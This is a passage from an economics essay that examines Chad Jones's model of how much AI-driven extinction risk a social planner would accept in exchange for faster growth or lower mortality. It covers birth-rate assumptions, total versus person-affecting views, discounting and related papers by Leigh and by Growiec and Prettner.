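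Births might also cancel only part of the fall in deaths. The next table gives the cutoffs at γ = 2.

| Share of the fall in deaths that lower births cancel | Halved death rate | Halved death rate and 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None (Jones's assumption) | 26% | 29% |
| A quarter | 19% | 23% |
| Half | 13% | 17% |
| Three quarters | 6.5% | 11% |
| All | 0% | 4.9% |

Lower mortality justifies more risk than 10 percent growth does until births cancel about four fifths of the fall in deaths.

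Jones anticipates the worry that a fixed birth rate makes the population grow faster forever. In his simpler example, the number of births per year is fixed, and the planner accepts up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double lifespans. This shows that the mortality gain doesn't require endless growth. But the population in the example still doubles before it levels off. To keep it at its original size, births would have to halve, and half as many people living twice as long would produce the same total welfare as before. The planner would then accept no risk for the longer lives.

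In a model like Jones's later version, holding the population constant can make longer lives look harmful. Halving the death rate makes each life worth only a third more, because people discount their own later years. To keep the population constant, births must also halve, so the total value of the lives that begin each year falls by a third. A planner who weighted every generation equally would count the lower death rate as a loss, because the model discounts the second century of one person's life but not the first century of the person who would have replaced them.

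It is hard to say which assumption about births is realistic. Birth rates have fallen along with death rates in nearly every country that has become rich, which makes Jones's four children per couple look high. A complete and immediate offset also seems unlikely, because people don't normally have fewer children because strangers have stopped dying. A fixed number of births per year lies between these cases. With Jones's baseline discounting and a population that would otherwise be constant, this assumption gives a cutoff of 17 percent for a halved death rate.

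### New people and people alive now

A planner who only adds up welfare sees no value in halving the death rate. This may seem perverse, but it follows from treating people as replaceable. A hundred people who each live for 200 years have 20,000 years of life between them, as do two successive generations of a hundred people who each live for 100 years. If every year is equally good, total welfare is the same in both cases.

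In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh discusses the underlying disagreement using a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, the sum of wellbeing matters, so an extra happy person makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who is alive, so making existing people happier is an improvement but creating additional happy people is not.

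A person-affecting planner has a strong reason to value longevity, because later births do not compensate people who die today for the years they lose. In Jones's formula, this planner leaves out births and discounts the future at ρ + m, so the birth rate does not affect the cutoff. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reaches its very high limits on acceptable risk by counting only existing people in this way.

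The next table compares these approaches at γ = 2. Jones specifies only the difference between ρ and b, so the table assumes that b is 1 percent, which keeps the population constant without AI. This implies that ρ is 2 percent in his baseline and 0.55 percent in his case with less discounting. Jones reports the 4.9 percent figure, but the other results are calculations that he does not report.

| Who counts and what happens to births | 10% growth, ρ = 2% | Halved death rate, ρ = 2% | Halved death rate, ρ = 0.55% |
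|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone; births per person stay fixed | 4.9% | 26% | 91% |
| Everyone; births per year stay fixed | 4.9% | 17% | 33% |
| Everyone; population stays the same size | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Only people alive now | 5.5% | 17% | 33% |

Mortality gains remain larger than consumption gains in three of the four rows. The 91 percent figure appears only when births per person stay fixed. When the number of births is fixed instead, counting everyone gives almost the same cutoffs as counting only the living, because longer lives benefit each future person about as much as each living one.

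*The Paradox of Doom* includes a setting that runs from 0, for a planner who cares only about average wellbeing at each date, to 1, for a planner who cares about the total, with intermediate views in between. For a planner at 0, a lower death rate has no value in Jones's model because it changes the number of people alive but not their average wellbeing. A planner at 0.5 would accept a 13 percent extinction risk to halve the death rate, the same as if a change in births had cancelled half of the fall in deaths.

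Jones also leaves out other species. According to Leigh, there may be 1,000 to 100,000 sentient vertebrates for every human, and most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish. If so, human survival could matter to animals mainly because future people might find ways to reduce their suffering. A planner who counted animals could not set the value of a world without humans at zero, as Jones does, and nobody knows whether that value would be positive or negative.

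### Lost generations

The total and person-affecting views differ most over the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. Leigh writes that roughly 100 billion humans have lived so far and that trillions more might follow. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for those who die but does not harm those who would have been born later. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no moral value, and points out that people talk about being good ancestors and dream about their great-great-grandchildren.

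He also thinks ordinary discount rates give absurd results when applied to lives. At 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. This is a good argument against discounting people for being born later, but it doesn't show that individuals are wrong to discount their own later years, so Jones's later version separates the two rates.

In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a forum discussion of the working paper, a commenter complained that Jones ignores the true arguments against extinction and so massively overvalues options that risk it. If the commenter meant the loss of future generations, the complaint is only partly fair, since Jones's planner does count them. Counting them makes extinction worse, but in the model it also makes the medicine more valuable, because every later generation benefits from it.

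This requires that people would never get the same medicine without AI. Suppose instead that ordinary research would halve the death rate D years later. Leaving consumption aside, and with a fixed number of births per year, the cutoff for a planner who counts everyone is

cutoff = (m₀ − m_AI) / (ρ + m₀) × (1 − e^(−ρD))

The first factor is what the cutoff would be if the medicine would never come without AI. The second is the share of humanity's discounted future that falls within the next D years, the only period in which AI changes the death rate. For a planner who counts only people alive now, the second factor is 1 − e^(−(ρ + m₀)D), the share of those people's discounted lives that falls within the same period. The next table applies both formulas to a wait of 50 years.

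| Time preference (ρ) | Medicine never comes without AI, either view | Comes 50 years later, everyone counts | Comes 50 years later, only people alive now count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 11% | 13% |
| 0.55% | 32% | 7.8% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 2.2% | 19% |

Discounting the future less has opposite effects on the two planners. The planner who counts only people alive today accepts more risk, because they have more to gain from living longer. The planner who counts everyone accepts less risk, because 50 years of better medicine is a tiny gain compared with the whole human future. With no discounting, this planner would accept no risk.

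The working paper's surprising conclusion, that concern for distant generations makes huge extinction risks worth taking, therefore depends on assuming that people would never learn to live longer without AI. That assumption may be reasonable over 50 years, especially for treatments that slow ageing, but it seems very unlikely to hold over the thousands of years that matter to a planner with a very low discount rate.

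### Whether extinction is worse than many separate deaths

Jones concedes that many people instinctively consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the death of 10 percent of people, but his planner treats the two as equivalent. For a planner who counts everyone, this equivalence again depends on births. In the 2023 model, births are a fixed share of the population, so a society that loses a tenth of its people stays a tenth smaller for ever. Its total welfare falls by exactly 10 percent, the same as the expected loss from a 10 percent extinction risk. But real populations can recover. If the survivors had enough children to keep the yearly number of births unchanged, the gap would close as the generation that suffered the losses died out.

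If the population recovers from the loss of 10 percent of its people, and every year of life is equally good, a 10 percent chance of extinction is (ρ + m₀) / ρ times as bad as that loss. That is 1.5 times as bad at a time preference (ρ) of 2 percent, 2.8 times at 0.55 percent and 11 times at 0.1 percent. A patient planner who simply adds up welfare should therefore reach the same conclusion as the instinct that Jones mentions. Leigh makes the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that an ordinary disaster lowers human welfare for a time, while extinction removes all the welfare that would have followed.

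Experiments suggest that many people do not consider human extinction uniquely bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most saw a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. Someone who only counts deaths would agree, since the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences.

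The participants compared outcomes, not probabilities, so their answers don't directly test Jones's equivalence, but they suggest that people's judgements depend on whether they have the lost future in mind. A planner who wanted to respect public opinion would have to decide whether to give more weight to people's first reaction or their prompted one.

A planner who is especially averse to extinction can also count it as k times as bad as the welfare it destroys, which divides every cutoff by k. With k = 2, the cutoff for growth and a halved death rate falls from 29.0 percent to 14.5 percent, and the cutoff for growth alone falls from 4.9 percent to 2.5 percent. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 7 percent would refuse even the AI with both benefits if k were above about 4. The objection can therefore change the decision, but it doesn't change the ratio between the two gains.

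### Why evolution might favour separate risks

One explanation for a special fear of shared risks is biological. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) surveys theories of how natural selection shapes attitudes to risk and time. Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* summarises one of its examples, in which people have either one child or two.

A simple version of that example, with one parent per child, shows why it matters whether people share a risk. If each person independently has an even chance of having one child or two, a large population reliably grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation. If a single coin toss decides for everyone, the population doubles in half of the generations and stays level in the rest, so its typical growth factor is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. After 100 generations, the population with independent risks will typically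 be about 360 times as large as the one with a shared risk. Selection therefore favours those who avoid the shared risk, even though each individual faces the same odds in both cases.

Later theory qualifies this. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes environmental variations, which change everyone's birth and death rates, from natural disasters, which cut the population at once. When fertility and mortality are the same at every age, as in Jones's model, sharing environmental risk does not affect long-run growth. *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) examines populations where these rates vary with age. But extinction would be the most extreme disaster, and no later growth could make up for it.

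The evolutionary argument may explain people's feelings, but it is weak evidence about how much risk they should accept. Natural selection favors traits that leave more descendants, whereas the planner's objective in Jones's model depends on how well and how long people live. Someone who learned that their fear of shared risks evolved this way could reasonably keep it or set it aside.

### Children as a hedge

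In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner apply similar reasoning to extinction. Each person will die, they write, "but we had better not all die on the same day". Parents who care about their children can partly make up for their own deaths by leaving descendants, but they can't do this for extinction, which kills the descendants too.

The model has a yearly extinction risk M, a yearly individual death rate m and a birth rate b, and no other reason to discount the future. A selfish person multiplies next year's welfare by (1 − M)(1 − m), so the two risks are interchangeable. Someone who cares equally about every member of their family line multiplies it by (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel, leaving only the extinction risk.

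Growiec and Prettner also consider the perspective of a gene. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so births replace only part of what deaths remove. With a constant population, the discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α), where M is the extinction risk, m is the death rate, and α measures how much of the genome a birth passes on. If α is 0.5, a 1 percent death rate adds half a percentage point to the discount rate, while a 1 percent extinction risk adds a full percentage point.

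We can use these formulas to test Jones's claim that mortality risk and extinction risk are in the same units. For a selfish person, cutting the yearly death rate by half a percentage point offsets an extra half point of yearly extinction risk. From the gene's perspective, with α at 0.5, the same cut offsets a quarter of a point. For someone who cares about the whole family line, it offsets nothing if births fall to keep the population constant, and the full half point if the birth rate stays fixed. Jones's claim is therefore correct for individuals who care about their own survival, but for society it depends on what happens to births.

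The paradox in the title is that people who come to think extinction is more likely become more impatient, which makes them less willing to invest in the distant future, including in preventing extinction. The same logic affects Jones's cutoffs. If humanity faced a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from causes unrelated to AI, the effective discount rate would rise by one percentage point. At γ = 2, the cutoff for a halved death rate would fall from 26 to 17 percent, because people would be less likely to live to enjoy the extra years. The cutoff for 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 5.5 percent.

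The same two economists found in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner would pay very large sums to prevent extinction, which appears to be the opposite conclusion. They reconcile the two by allowing an exception to the paradox when people believe that a measure will reduce the extinction risk. Those people can approve the measure and become more patient at the same time. This exception is large because it covers any safety research that people expect to work. The paradox applies fully only to investments that leave the extinction risk unchanged, such as a medical project that would take decades to lengthen anyone's life.
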